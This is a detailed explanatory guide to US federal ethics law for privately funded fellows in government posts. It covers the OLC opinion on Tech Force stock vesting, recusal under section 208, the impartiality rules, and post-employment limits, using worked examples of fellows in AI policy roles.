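Fellows whom an agency hires directly cannot rely on the IPA, so they have to show that any outside money is not compensation for their government work. OLC's March opinion, which OPM requested for Tech Force, is about people in this position. Tech Force's partner companies can nominate their own employees to take leave and fill temporary federal jobs. Many of these employees hold restricted stock units, which are company stock that vests in instalments as long as the employee stays. Explaining the request in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), wrote that nearly everyone the government wanted from the private sector would have substantial deferred pay of this kind, and argued that making recruits forfeit it would be unworkable.

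OLC's test is whether there is an "intentional, direct link" between the outside compensation and the government service. A looser connection is not enough. OLC looks at six factors, without treating the list as complete:

1. whether the agency and the payer have a substantial relationship or a pattern of dealings
2. whether the employee is in a position to influence the government for the payer
3. whether the payer has expressed an intent to compensate the employee for government service
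4. whether the circumstances suggest that the payer had some other motive
5. whether people outside government would get the payments too
6. whether the payer distributes the money on a basis unrelated to government service

#### The facts OLC assumed

OPM asked OLC to consider a hypothetical large, publicly traded technology company with a varied business and contracts with the host agency. In December 2024, before anyone had discussed Tech Force with the employee, the company awarded the employee stock under its standard pay practices. The stock vests in equal quarterly instalments over three years. The only condition is continued employment, which includes time on leave.

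In January 2026 the employee took unpaid leave from the company and began a 12-month federal job at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the main federal pay scale. The job involves separate technology projects and no policymaking. OPM also told OLC to assume that the employee would stay out of every matter affecting the company. OLC added that the people OPM meant to recruit were young and relatively inexperienced, with standardised pay. It did not consider executives' pay packages or stock in start-ups.

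#### How OLC reasoned

OLC was not very concerned about the company's contracts with the agency. They could be a problem if the agency were small and the contract large, or if the company depended on the contract for much of its revenue. But OLC treated recusal as largely removing the concern about influence, because an employee who is recused (stays out of the company's matters) has little ability to help the company.

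OLC's test for the payer's expressed intent is also easy to meet. A company meets it by confirming that it does not mean to pay for government service, or even by staying silent. In 2022 OLC approved a mortgage benefit that Stanford University continued for a professor on government leave, and accepted Stanford's explanation that it wanted to let faculty pursue a "higher calling". A technology company could give a similar reason for a leave policy designed for public service.

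Because payers can easily control what they say, OLC gave more attention to how the company treats employees who take leave for other reasons. A company's best evidence would be a record of granting leave for other outside jobs on the same terms. OGE had questioned whether medical, parental and other personal leave should count in the comparison. OLC decided that it counts, but for much less, since employers often have no choice about granting it. Giving employees in government better terms than those on leave for other jobs could count against a company. OPM had mentioned up to 13 months of health insurance for employees on "civic leave", and OLC warned that this might be a problem if employees on leave for other work did not get the same.

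The vesting dates and amounts were also fixed in December 2024, so the government job had no effect on what the employee would receive. OLC cited a letter it wrote in 1976 about White House Fellows on leave from companies. Under that letter, a company could count the fellowship year as a year of service, so that the fellow later qualified for longer holidays. It could not give the fellow several weeks of paid holiday, or money instead, as a benefit earned during the fellowship. OLC treated the stock like the longer holidays because the employee had already earned it and the government year only counted toward the vesting period. It admitted that the stock was a closer question. The comparison is imperfect because stock that vests during the year is worth money immediately, while the extra holiday comes only after the fellow returns.

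The opinion's main warning also comes from the 1976 letter. OLC has long been reluctant to approve discretionary payments from an employer that knows the recipient is, or is about to become, a federal employee. It declined to say how it would treat a discretionary stock award made shortly before or after the company nominated the recipient for Tech Force, and it advised companies to make such awards before they decide on nominations. New stock awarded during the federal job could also create the forbidden link, although the 1976 letter accepted, in theory, an award made solely for past work.

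#### The holding and footnote 4

OLC held that letting previously earned stock vest during government service does not violate section 209 "as a facial matter", meaning that the arrangement OPM described is generally lawful but the facts of a particular case could still make it illegal. In footnote 4, OLC added that its conclusions do not depend on the employer being a technology company or the employee joining Tech Force, and could apply to other payers and recipients in a similar situation. Kupor urged readers to look at the footnote and promised further exchange programmes.

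A sponsor could use footnote 4 for deferred pay that its staff earned before entering government. The footnote is much less useful for a new salary covering the period in government, which is what most fellowships provide.

### Fellow A without an IPA agreement

If the Commerce Department had hired Fellow A as an ordinary term employee on a federal salary instead of using the IPA, and the nonprofit had kept paying A $113,000 a year, the first three elements of the offence would plainly be present. The outcome would depend on whether the $113,000 was compensation for A's work at Commerce.

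A fellowship's own publicity is the obvious evidence against it, because a sponsor that advertises a salary for a year in a federal agency comes close to saying that it intends to pay for government service. That alone might not make the arrangement unlawful. OLC gives expressed intent relatively little weight, and the sponsor could say, as Stanford did, that it wants to help people answer a higher calling. But with that wording, its payments would still be very different from Stanford's.

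Stanford chose only whether to grant leave, and the mortgage benefit followed automatically. A's nonprofit, by contrast, would be choosing to pay a salary to someone it knew was a federal official, and OLC has been reluctant to approve that kind of discretionary payment. The salary would also depend on the placement. If it started when A joined Commerce and stopped when A left, it would be hard to argue that the nonprofit paid it on a basis unrelated to government service.

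Paying fellows at think tanks too would help the sponsor on the comparison with people outside government. Horizon does this, but it pays its junior think tank fellows much less than its agency fellows. Seniority may explain the gap. But OLC declined in 1976 to approve an Exxon policy that calculated leave pay differently for government and non-government employees, so a sponsor would need to show that the difference had nothing to do with where the fellow worked.

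A's job would also count against the arrangement. OLC relied on the fact that the post was technical and involved no policymaking, but A works on chip export rules. Recusal from the nonprofit's financial affairs would not remove A's influence over a policy that the nonprofit may care about. On the other hand, the nonprofit may have no contracts with Commerce, and wanting better public policy is arguably a motive other than paying an employee.

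The IPA makes A's salary lawful. Without it, the factors together would point towards a violation, mainly because the salary is new money that depends on the government job. The sponsor's stated purpose matters less. If a sponsor cannot meet the IPA's requirements, careful wording may not make the arrangement lawful, but the sponsor can ask the agency to pay the whole salary instead.

### Fellow C's unvested stock

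Fellow C, on unpaid leave from an AI company, is much closer to the case OLC approved. C's stock can probably keep vesting if the company awarded it in the ordinary course, before anyone was considering C's move to government, and if the vesting schedule is the same for anyone on leave. An ethics official should ask for the award letter, the leave policy, and examples of employees who took leave for other kinds of work. The company should also confirm in writing that it is not paying C for government service.

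OLC deliberately left start-ups out of its opinion because their pay policies are less settled, and they may use stock to save on salaries more than to retain staff. If C comes from a young AI company, the opinion is only a guide. The facts OLC considered also don't cover a senior employee with an individually negotiated package. C's safest course is to accept no new stock until the government job ends. Any health insurance the company continues should be available on equal terms to employees who take leave for other jobs.

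None of the six factors measures how much the payment is worth. C's stock could be worth many times A's salary and still pass, while A's $113,000 would probably fail without the IPA. That fits section 209, which concerns payment for government service, but it leaves section 208 as almost the only protection against C favouring the company. If C's job is AI policy or buying AI systems, staying out of everything that affects the company could leave C with little to do.

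### The debate over Tech Force

This reliance on recusal troubled Richard Painter, who was a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, he said the danger was in section 208, which OLC had touched on only briefly because OPM told it to assume recusal. He doubted recusal would be easy for people who advise on AI while holding AI stock. "In the Bush administration, this would have been a no-go," he said. Michael Fallings, a lawyer at a firm that works on public sector cases, asked whether such employees would be more loyal to the company or the government.

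Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), objected to the programme as a whole. She said the government had pushed out thousands of its own technologists and was now replacing them with people who might still be "beholden to an outside employer". She thought company employees should leave their jobs before entering government.

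OPM has responded more fully to the concern about pay than to the one about recusal. Its spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the opinion brought clarity and would help recruit people from the private sector. Kupor argued that stock earned in earlier years and vesting on its original terms is not payment for government work. When Tech Force began, he said OPM had "run down all the various conflict issues" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He was less categorical in April. *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that he would not dismiss the risk of conflicts and thought some risk worth taking. He said OPM would not let people from the private sector make procurement decisions. That safeguard is useful, but Painter's concern was advice on technology, which can affect a company's value long before anyone signs a contract.

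OLC also assumed young, relatively inexperienced staff on standard packages, but OPM's spokesperson expected the opinion to apply mainly to the more than 100 managers whom Tech Force wanted from partner companies. Some managers may fit OLC's description closely enough, but an agency should check each one's pay and duties before relying on the opinion. OPM has since added partners such as Scale AI and Cognition AI, so the questions about start-up stock that OLC left open may now arise.

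#### How Tech Force has worked since

The programme has grown more slowly than planned. LawAI's *US Tech Force* gives its goal as 1,000 hires a year and predicts delays, partly because security clearances are slow and OPM recruits people whom other agencies must then hire and pay for. By mid-November 2026 the programme had about 500 engineers, roughly half the initial goal, though Kupor said it was "going really well", according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That total does not show how many are on leave from companies or still hold unvested stock.

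OPM is expanding the programme anyway. The Pentagon started a branch called War Force in June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*). *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) describes plans for tracks in individual departments. At a roundtable OPM hosted, officials from the Pentagon, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services presented examples of Tech Force staff working on modernisation projects.

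The most specific conflict allegation so far concerns Kupor. In June 2026 he reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of stock in Robinhood, a Tech Force partner that he had publicly promoted. CREW's *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor's potential financial conflicts of interest* asks OPM's inspector general to examine whether he broke ethics rules, including section 208. The complaint does not affect whether participants may keep their stock. CREW also said it was unclear what safeguards Tech Force had for participants who return to the private sector.

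## Step three: decide which matters the fellow must stay out of

A fellow whose pay is lawful can still commit a crime by working on the wrong matter. Section 208 of title 18 bars executive branch officials from work that would affect their own financial interests, or those of certain people and organisations close to them. For a detailee, those organisations include the sponsor but not the sponsor's funder. A separate impartiality rule, which carries no criminal penalty, covers some ties that section 208 omits, but it rarely covers a funder either.

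### The sponsor's interests count as the fellow's own

Section 208 applies when an official takes part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, knowing that someone on a fixed list has a financial interest in it. The list in the U.S. Code covers:

- the official, and the official's spouse, minor children and general partners
- any organisation the official serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee
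- anyone with whom the official is negotiating for a future job, or already has an arrangement about one

The law treats the interests of everyone else on the list as the official's own. These include the sponsor's interests, because a detailee remains the sponsor's employee. Cusick explained in the 2006 OGE memo that a detailee without a waiver may not take official action that would directly and predictably affect the home institution's finances. For example, a university employee who supervises a federal research project and sees that it needs more work cannot recommend the university for that work. The Department of Energy's *Summary Standards of Conduct Provisions and Conflict-of-Interest Laws for IPA Assignees* requires everyone joining the department on an IPA assignment to sign a certification that discusses these laws.

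Nonprofits have financial interests too, even though nobody owns them. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, an Education Department employee serves without pay on the board of a charity called Kinder World. The employee must stay out of the review of the charity's grant application because the grant would affect the charity's finances.

Fellows seldom make the final decision, but they can still participate personally and substantially in a matter. Advice or a recommendation is substantial participation if it is significant to the matter, and directly supervising someone else's work on the matter is personal participation. Routine or peripheral involvement does not count as substantial.

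### Particular matters

A particular matter is government business focused on the interests of specific people, or of a discrete and identifiable class. Safety standards for trucks on interstate highways qualify because they focus on one industry, but an Internal Revenue Service change to how taxpayers calculate depreciation does not, because the class it affects is too broad. Legislation can also qualify. The Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (1996) treated a provision on prescription drug prices as a particular matter even if it was part of a much larger health bill.

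A national strategy to promote AI across the economy would therefore probably fall outside section 208. A rule on exports of advanced chips probably falls within it, because it focuses on the companies that make, sell and use those chips. OGE calls such a rule a matter of "general applicability", because it affects a class without naming parties. A decision on one company's export licence is a matter involving specific parties. Section 208 covers both kinds of matter, but the difference is important for the university exemption and the impartiality rule.

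### Direct and predictable effect

The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the gain or loss. An effect can be direct even if it takes time to appear, but not if the causal chain is weak or depends on events that are speculative or unrelated to the matter. An effect that reaches the interest only through the general economy is not direct either.

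An effect is predictable if there is a real, rather than speculative, possibility that it will occur. The size of the gain or loss does not matter and need not be known.

The regulations illustrate this with an employee of the National Library of Medicine who is asked to help evaluate bids for a computer system. The employee and a spouse own most of a company called DEF. If DEF has bid, the employee cannot take part, because an award to any bidder would affect DEF. If a competitor has bid but DEF has not, the employee may take part. Winning might strengthen the competitor, but any effect on DEF would be "at most indirect and speculative".

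### The funder is not on the list

Section 208 lists whose financial interests count as the fellow's own, and an employer's donors are not on the list. A foundation that pays for a fellow through a sponsor is not the fellow's employer, so its investments do not count, however large they are. Courts generally read criminal statutes narrowly and would be unlikely to add donors to the list.

The sponsor's interests count, but an ethics official who tries to bring in the funder's interests through them would be relying on the kind of weak causal chain that the regulations exclude. If a rule raises the value of the funder's shares, the funder has more money to give, and the sponsor may receive a larger grant. But the funder would first have to decide to give more and to give it to this sponsor, and neither decision has anything to do with the rule.

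The rule is less settled if the funder and the sponsor are closely connected, for instance because the funder controls the sponsor. When the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) last revised the Standards of Conduct, an agency asked it for an example of how section 208 applies when a matter could affect a parent, affiliate or subsidiary of an employee's outside employer. OGE declined in *Modernization Updates to Standards of Ethical Conduct* (2024) because it feared that officials would misapply the example, and said that a legal advisory would be a better place for guidance. An official who finds that a funder controls a sponsor should ask OGE for advice. An ordinary grant, even a large one, does not make the funder a parent of the sponsor.

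### Fellow A and the chip export rule

Suppose the Commerce Department asks Fellow A to help draft a rule restricting exports of advanced chips. The rule is probably a particular matter, and helping to draft it is personal and substantial participation. The remaining question is whether anyone on the list has a financial interest that the rule would directly and predictably affect.

A's nonprofit makes no chips and sells nothing to companies that do. Its grant and A's salary stay the same whether the rule is strict or lenient. The funder's shares in an AI company might rise, but the funder is not on the list of parties whose interests count. Section 208 therefore probably does not bar A from working on the rule.

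Even this answer depends on facts that could change during the year. The table assumes that the rule would directly affect the AI company, perhaps by limiting the chips it can install in its overseas data centres. If the rule would help the company only by slowing its foreign competitors, the effect may be too indirect for section 208 to apply, even if A owns shares.

| New fact | Does section 208 now apply? |
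|---|---|
| A negotiates for a job at the AI company | Yes |
| A negotiates for a job with the funder | Yes. The funder's interests, including its shares, now count as A's own |
| A joins the funder's board | Yes, for the same reason |
| A or A's spouse owns shares in the company | Yes, unless the holding is small enough for an exemption |
| The nonprofit has invested its own reserves in the company | Yes, if A knows about the investment and no exemption covers it |
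| The nonprofit's grant is larger if the rule is strict | Yes. The rule would affect the nonprofit's income |
| The funder buys more shares in the company | No |

A possible job with the funder is perhaps the easiest of these to overlook. Many fellows look for their next post near the end of a placement, and a foundation that funds AI policy work is an obvious choice. The Standards require recusal even before negotiations begin, so a fellow who sends an unsolicited CV must stay out of matters affecting the possible employer until it turns them down or two months pass without a reply. A commenter on the proposed revisions asked for a shorter period because hiring now moves faster, but the Office of Government Ethics kept the two months in its 2024 rule.

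The grant agreement also matters. Few funders would openly make a payment depend on the content of a federal rule, but an agreement might tie the next instalment to "policy impact". An official would then have to ask whether A's work on the rule could help the nonprofit earn that payment. The hope that a satisfied funder will renew the grant is probably too speculative to require A to stay out.

### Fellow B's contracts and Fellow C's employer

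Fellow B's position is much harder, because B's research centre holds contracts with the host agency. B must stay out of any decision to extend those contracts or add work to them, and any evaluation of the centre's performance under them. If the centre bids for new work, B cannot evaluate its proposal or a competitor's. The same is probably true if the centre is only a subcontractor in someone else's bid.

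B can work on contracts in which the centre has no part, even if one of the centre's rivals wins them. The difficult cases arise before anyone has bid. If B helps design a research programme that only two or three organisations, including the centre, could carry out, the choice of topic could affect the centre's finances. An agency that brings in a leading specialist from a leading laboratory should expect this problem.

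If an outside position would force an employee to stay out of work that is central to the job, the agency can make the employee give up that position. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, the Bureau of Land Management may require an employee to resign as unpaid vice president of a wild horse foundation before taking a policy-level post. This remedy would not help with B, because resigning from the research centre would end the IPA assignment. The agency has to rely on recusal, grant a waiver or give B different work.

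The Standards usually do not require a written recusal statement, but they recommend keeping a record. It is sensible to list the centre's contracts before B's assignment starts, and to tell B's supervisor and colleagues which ones B must avoid.

Fellow C has two conflicts. C's unvested stock is a personal financial interest, and the AI company is still C's employer during unpaid leave, so its interests almost certainly count as C's own. C must stay out of the company's contracts and AI industry rules that would directly affect the company. Selling shares would not solve this, because C would still be the company's employee.

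If C resigned instead, section 208 would no longer treat the company's interests as C's own, although any stock C kept would still count. The impartiality rules would then apply, normally for one year, or for two if the company made certain special payments to C before C entered government. In 2024 the Office of Government Ethics tightened the two-year rule because more companies had adopted written policies that favour people entering government, such as faster vesting of stock. A payment under such a policy can now lead to the two-year recusal even though the company wrote the policy in advance.

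### The exemption for staff on leave from universities

Section 208 would otherwise keep many professors out of the policy work agencies want them for, since rules on research funding affect nearly every university. OGE can exempt financial interests that are too remote or inconsequential to affect an official's integrity, and it has done so for university staff. The exemption, 5 C.F.R. 2640.203(b) (*Miscellaneous exemptions*, 2014), lets someone on leave from an institution of higher education work on matters of general applicability that affect the institution, as long as the effect on it is not special or distinct.

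The regulation gives two examples. An engineering professor on leave from Berkeley may help the Defense Department write new standards for overseeing its grants, because the standards affect Berkeley only as one of many grantees. Another professor may not help design a grant programme for jet propulsion research if their university is one of two or three likely to win the money. An AI programme could raise the same problem if it needed a computing cluster that only a few universities own.

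The exemption has other limits:

- It never covers matters with specific parties, such as a grant application from the university.
- It does not cover the professor's own interests, such as salary or tenure.
- It does not apply to a detailee who keeps working part-time for the university, because, as Cusick pointed out, that person is not on leave.

Nonprofit sponsors do not qualify because they are not institutions of higher education. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) took that term from education law, where it covers colleges, universities and similar nonprofit institutions that teach students after secondary school. A commenter thought the meaning was too obvious to need a definition, but OGE kept the definition and explained more generally that exemptions from a criminal statute have to be specific.

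The distinction is hard to justify on principle. The new oversight standards would affect a think tank that receives Defense Department grants in the same way as Berkeley, yet the think tank's detailee would need an individual waiver to work on them. But "nonprofit" covers everything from large research institutes to small groups with a single source of income, so OGE would find it harder to conclude that nonprofits' interests are always remote. Fellow A needs no exemption, because Fellow A's nonprofit has no financial stake in the export rule. The exemption would not help Fellow B with the centre's contracts, even if a university ran the centre.

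### Why agencies disagree about waivers

An agency can also waive a conflict for one person. Before starting on the matter, the fellow must describe it, fully disclose the financial interest, and receive a written decision that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the fellow's integrity. The official responsible for the appointment, or someone with delegated authority, makes that decision. Where practicable, the agency must consult OGE before granting the waiver, and OGE receives a copy.

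Agencies apply this test to detailees differently. Cusick reported that some had granted waivers to detailees who managed federal grants involving their home institutions, provided the grants had nothing to do with the detailees' own past or future work there. Other agencies refused waivers in the same circumstances, arguing that a detailee's main loyalty appears to be to the home institution, which makes it hard to call the conflict insubstantial. Cusick did not say which side was right and advised agencies to consult OGE.

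Most NIH detailees advised on research policy or scientific priorities, which affected their home institutions only as members of a large category. In its 2007 guidance, NIH considered that conflict suitable for a waiver, but still required detailees to stay out of matters that could directly and predictably affect their own finances. A similar waiver could let someone from a nonprofit work on roughly the same matters as the exemption allows for a professor.

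The argument about loyalty is strongest for people who have spent a long career at the home institution and have a post waiting for them there. A fellow who joined a sponsor a few months earlier to enter government probably feels less attached to it, though the sponsor still pays the salary. The size of the financial interest matters too. An agency could reasonably grant a waiver when the sponsor has a small stake in a general rule, but it should be much more reluctant to let Fellow B manage a contract that pays a large share of the research centre's costs.

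### The impartiality rule

Some relationships can make an official look biased without falling under section 208. The Standards of Conduct deal with these in 5 C.F.R. 2635.502, which OGE revised with effect from 15 August 2024. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) includes those revisions. Its main test has three parts:

1. The matter involves specific parties.
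2. Someone with whom the official has a "covered relationship" is a party or represents one.
3. A reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question the official's impartiality.

If all three are true, the official should not take part without the agency's permission.

#### Whether the sponsor and the funder are covered

The sponsor is covered because an official has a covered relationship with anyone who employed them within the last year, and with anyone with whom they have a financial relationship beyond ordinary consumer purchases. For a detailee, this rule adds to section 208 mainly when the sponsor has no money at stake, for example when it represents another organisation in a dispute before the agency. For a fellow who has left the sponsor to become a federal employee, it is the main restriction on working on the sponsor's business, and it lasts for a year after the resignation.

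The funder is usually not covered, because the fellow has no direct dealings with it. But it would be covered if the fellow had worked or consulted for it within the last year, was asking it for a personal grant, or had a spouse, parent or child who worked there. Before 2024, the rule on children's employers applied only to dependent children, but OGE removed that limit.

Even a covered relationship with the funder would often not require a fellow to stay out of a matter, because the main test is whether the funder is a party to the matter or represents one. If Fellow A reviewed an export licence for the AI company, the company would be the party, and the funder would only be a shareholder. The chip export rule has no specific parties. In one of the regulation's examples, a Labor Department employee may help draft workplace safety legislation that will raise costs for a spouse's employer,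 because the legislation involves no specific parties.

#### The catch-all clause

Under paragraph (a)(3), employees who are concerned that other circumstances would raise a question about their impartiality "should use the process" in the rule to decide whether to take part. In the regulation's example, a Defense Department employee tests a jet engine made by a company division that the employee's lifelong best friend runs. Friendship is not a covered relationship, but the employee could justifiably conclude that a reasonable person would object.

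The Office of Government Ethics confirmed in 2024 that the clause can extend to matters of general applicability, though it declined a commenter's request to add an example involving a general rule to the proposed revisions. It also explained that the impartiality rules do not require an effect on the employee's finances. Fellow A could therefore use the clause to raise the question of the funder's shares, even though neither section 208 nor the main impartiality test covers them.

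The clause's weakness is that it depends on the fellow being concerned. A fellow who doesn't know what the funder owns has no reason to be concerned, and many won't know, particularly if the sponsor pools money from several donors.

#### Who decides

The employee makes the first judgement and can ask an ethics official or a supervisor for help. The agency designee, an official with authority to make these decisions, can then allow the employee to take part if the government's interest in the employee's participation outweighs the concern about appearances. The factors the designee may consider include:

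- the nature of the relationship
- the financial effect on the other person or organisation
- how much discretion the employee has
- how sensitive the matter is
- whether someone else could do the work
- whether a change in duties would solve the problem

The employee's reputation for honesty is irrelevant. Once the designee has authorised the work, the employee cannot withdraw from it because of the same appearance problem.

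The designee can also step in without being asked, but the regulation describes that power only for household members' interests and covered relationships in matters with specific parties. Read literally, it would not let the designee start a review of Fellow A's work on the export rule. Supervisors have more freedom, and in 2024 OGE added a note reminding agencies that they may withhold an assignment because of appearance concerns outside the impartiality rules. OGE explained that the note creates no new authority, since supervisors already have broad discretion over assignments.

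If A did raise the matter, most of the factors would be easy to assess. The relationship is indirect, but the rule is sensitive and A has significant influence over its wording. If the funder's stake is small, the designee could reasonably let A continue, perhaps with a permanent official reviewing A's drafts. If the stake is large and the company has a strong interest in one provision, someone else should write that provision.

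### Whether a funder's policy aims should count

Suppose that A's funder owns no shares in any AI company but has spent years arguing for strict limits on chip exports. The funder has no financial interest for section 208 to impute to A, even if the law treated funders like employers. The impartiality rule ends with a note that nothing in it suggests that employees must stay out of a matter because of their "political, religious, or moral views". A's own belief in strict limits is therefore no reason for recusal.

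Those who think a funder's aims should count can point out that the impartiality rule already covers non-financial loyalties. In one example, a tax official chairs the annual fundraising drive of a group that restores an old railway station, and would be right to stay out of a decision on the group's tax status. A fellow's ties to a funder may be stronger. The funder's money pays the fellow's salary, and in a small field it may also support many of the fellow's possible next employers. The fellow therefore has a reason to please the funder whether or not the funder owns any stock. This could also affect policy more than a modest shareholding would, especially in a small office.

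The note on political views does not fully answer this argument, because it protects views that employees hold themselves. A fellow who would have written a different rule if not for the funder is not acting on their own views.

The two are hard to tell apart. Funders tend to support people who already agree with them, so a fellow who favours strict export limits may have held that opinion long before receiving any money, and an ethics official has no reliable way to find out. A ban based on a funder's aims would also be very hard to limit. It could exclude a professor whose research centre depends on a foundation with strong opinions, or a specialist on loan from an environmental group. It would fit badly with the IPA's requirement of mutual concern.

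A test based on funders' beliefs would also be open to abuse, because each administration could use it to get rid of fellows backed by foundations it disliked. A financial-interest test is narrower, but two officials with opposite politics should usually reach the same answer under it.

The stronger argument is against treating policy aims alone as a legal conflict, mainly because nobody could apply such a rule consistently. But an agency can still ask about the fellow's dependence on the funder, which is easier to establish than belief. It can find out whether the funder chose this fellow, receives reports on the fellow's government work, or has a say in renewing the fellowship. If any of these is true, the fellow has good reason to use the catch-all clause, and a supervisor has good reason to give the most sensitive drafting to someone else.

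## Step four: limit contacts with government on the sponsor's behalf

Besides the limits section 208 puts on a fellow's official work, sections 203 and 205 of title 18 limit what the fellow may do for the sponsor while in the government post. A nonprofit with an employee on detail at the Commerce Department might ask that employee to call another agency about a late grant, and the employee would have to refuse. Once the placement ends, section 207 applies instead and restricts a returning fellow much less, especially in policy work.

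### During the placement

Section 205, in the U.S. Code's *Activities of officers and employees in claims against and other matters affecting the Government*, bars an official from acting as "agent or attorney" for anyone before a federal agency or court. The ban applies to any particular matter if the federal government is a party to it or has a direct and substantial stake in it. It covers both paid and unpaid help, and it applies at every agency, not just the host. Official duties are exempt, so Fellow A can argue the Commerce Department's case for a chip export rule to the State Department, but cannot deliver the nonprofit's comments on the rule to either department.

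Section 203 bars an official from accepting pay for representing someone before the government, even if a colleague does the representing and the official only shares in the proceeds. OGE's summary of the law, *Compensation to Members of Congress, officers, others in matters affecting the Government*, counts bonuses as pay, and the ban still applies if the money arrives after the official has left. A fixed salary from a sponsor is unlikely to cause trouble. But if Fellow B's research centre gave its staff a bonus whenever a colleague persuaded an agency to sign a new contract, B should decline any share earned during the detail.

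The question often comes up with federal grants, as Cusick explained. A professor on detail may also be the principal investigator, or head, of a grant-funded university project. The professor may write the next application and be listed on it as principal investigator, but may not sign it or submit it to the agency. A co-investigator who is neither a federal employee nor a detailee must do that. The agency can settle the matter in the IPA agreement by asking the university to name a co-investigator for such contacts or by barring the professor from continuing as principal investigator.

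This distinction is rather formal, since reviewers will still see the professor's name on the application, but it keeps the professor out of the meetings and phone calls where an insider would have the greatest advantage.

The sponsor's dealings with the host agency need the same care. Fellow A may ask for a longer assignment, because officials are allowed to represent themselves. But if the nonprofit wants the department to reimburse more of A's salary or take a second fellow, someone else at the nonprofit should make the request.

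The ban is hardest on part-time detailees, who must avoid such contacts even on the days they work for the sponsor. It is much less strict for assignments of 130 days or fewer. A professor who has spent 40 days advising the Commerce Department could sign a university's grant application to NIH, or even one to Commerce if the professor had not worked on that matter as an official. After 60 days, the professor could no longer represent the university on applications pending at Commerce, but could still represent it at NIH.

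### After the return to the sponsor

Section 207 restricts only what former officials, including former detailees, do for others, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. It does not stop a fellow from returning to the sponsor or taking any other job. Its two broadest limits, in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, concern matters with specific parties, such as a contract, a licence or a lawsuit. If a fellow worked on such a matter personally and substantially, the fellow may never contact the government about it on someone else's behalf with the intent to influence it. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only pending under the fellow's official responsibility during the last year of service. For example, a former detailee who helped evaluate applications for a grant may not negotiate the terms of an application on behalf of any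 institution.

General policy work usually falls outside both limits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States* gives the example of an official who drafts a rule for a type of medical device that only three or four companies make or are developing. The official may later represent one of those companies on the same rule, because it would also apply to any manufacturer that entered the market. Similarly, few companies make the most advanced chips, but an export rule that applies to anyone who makes them has no specific parties. Fellow A could help write that rule, return to the nonprofit, and the following week ask former colleagues at Commerce to tighten it.

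A could not contact the department about a company's licence application that A had reviewed. If A had helped defend the rule against a trade association's lawsuit, A could not represent anyone before the government in that case either. If A had worked on a trade or treaty negotiation, then for a year A could not use confidential information from it to advise anyone about the negotiation, even privately. But the statute defines these negotiations narrowly, and an informal understanding with allies about chip controls would probably not count.

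Fellow B could benefit from the same gap. If B helped design a research programme before any bidder had come forward, section 207 would not normally stop B from presenting the centre's bid later. The main protection is section 208, which may have kept B off the design work. That changes if the agency had already decided to give the work to the centre without competition, because the matter then had a specific party from the start.

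Even when a ban applies, a former fellow may help behind the scenes. In another of the regulation's examples, a former official who administered a research contract joins the contractor and writes a paper on whom to contact at the agency and what to say. This is lawful because the official does not contact the agency. A former fellow may also lobby Congress or argue the sponsor's case in a newspaper. The sponsor's other employees can contact the agency, because the restrictions apply only to the fellow. But a sponsor that persuades a former fellow to break section 207 commits a crime too.

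Under procurement law, a former detailee who held certain roles on a contract of $10 million or more may not even accept compensation from the contractor for a year, as Cusick noted.

### The one-year limit for senior staff

One part of section 207 does cover general policy. For a year after leaving a senior position, a former official may not contact the old department or agency on anyone else's behalf to seek official action on any matter. If this limit applied to Fellow A, A would have to wait a year before asking Commerce to tighten the export rule.

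Congress mostly used pay to decide who is senior, which is awkward when some or all of the pay comes from outside. For detailees, OGE uses a test that Cusick set out in 2006 on OLC's advice. The detailee's total pay, from federal and outside sources together, must be at least 86.5 percent of the rate for level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. At least one of these conditions must also be true:

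1. The federal job ordinarily pays that much.
2. The agency reimburses the outside employer at least that much, not counting benefits.
3. The agency pays the detailee directly, and this payment brings the detailee's total salary up to that amount.

OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) puts level II at $228,000, so the threshold for 2026 is 0.865 × $228,000 = $197,220.

| Detailee | Outside salary | Agency's reimbursement | Does the one-year limit apply? |
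|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow A | $113,000 | Any share | No, because total pay is $84,220 too low |
| Fellow B in an ordinary job | $260,000 | None | No |
| Fellow B in an ordinary job | $260,000 | 70 percent ($182,000) | No |
| Fellow B in an ordinary job | $260,000 | 80 percent ($208,000) | Yes |
| Fellow B in a job that ordinarily pays $197,220 or more | $260,000 | None | Yes |

In an ordinary job, B becomes senior once the agency reimburses about 76 percent of B's salary. The third condition is unlikely to affect B, because B's outside salary is probably too high for the agency to top up.

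#### Why the source of the money matters

The three conditions come from *Applicability of the Post-Employment Restrictions*, an Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) opinion of 26 June 2000. The Energy Department had asked about people on assignment from universities and state and local governments. All of them earned at least the threshold salary, then level 5 of the Senior Executive Service. OLC concluded that the one-year limit covered everyone except people in less senior jobs whose home employer paid the whole salary and received a reimbursement below the threshold.

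The department argued that many of its detailees did ordinary work, and that it paid more only to compete with universities and companies. OLC answered that Congress had chosen a bright-line rule so that nobody would have to assess each job. It also pointed out that people on the ordinary federal pay scale can have weighty responsibilities, such as appearing before the Supreme Court. OLC was looking for the agency's own judgement of what the work was worth, because a high salary from a university may only show how much the university values the employee.

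OLC admitted that this produces an apparent anomaly. Suppose two fellows in ordinary jobs each earn $200,000, of which the agency covers $20,000. The first gets $180,000 from a sponsor and $20,000 directly from the agency, so the one-year limit applies. The second gets the full $200,000 from a sponsor, and the agency reimburses the sponsor $20,000, so the limit does not apply. OLC explained that an agency can pay a detailee directly only after deciding that the duties warrant the higher pay, but makes no such decision when it reimburses a sponsor for a small amount.

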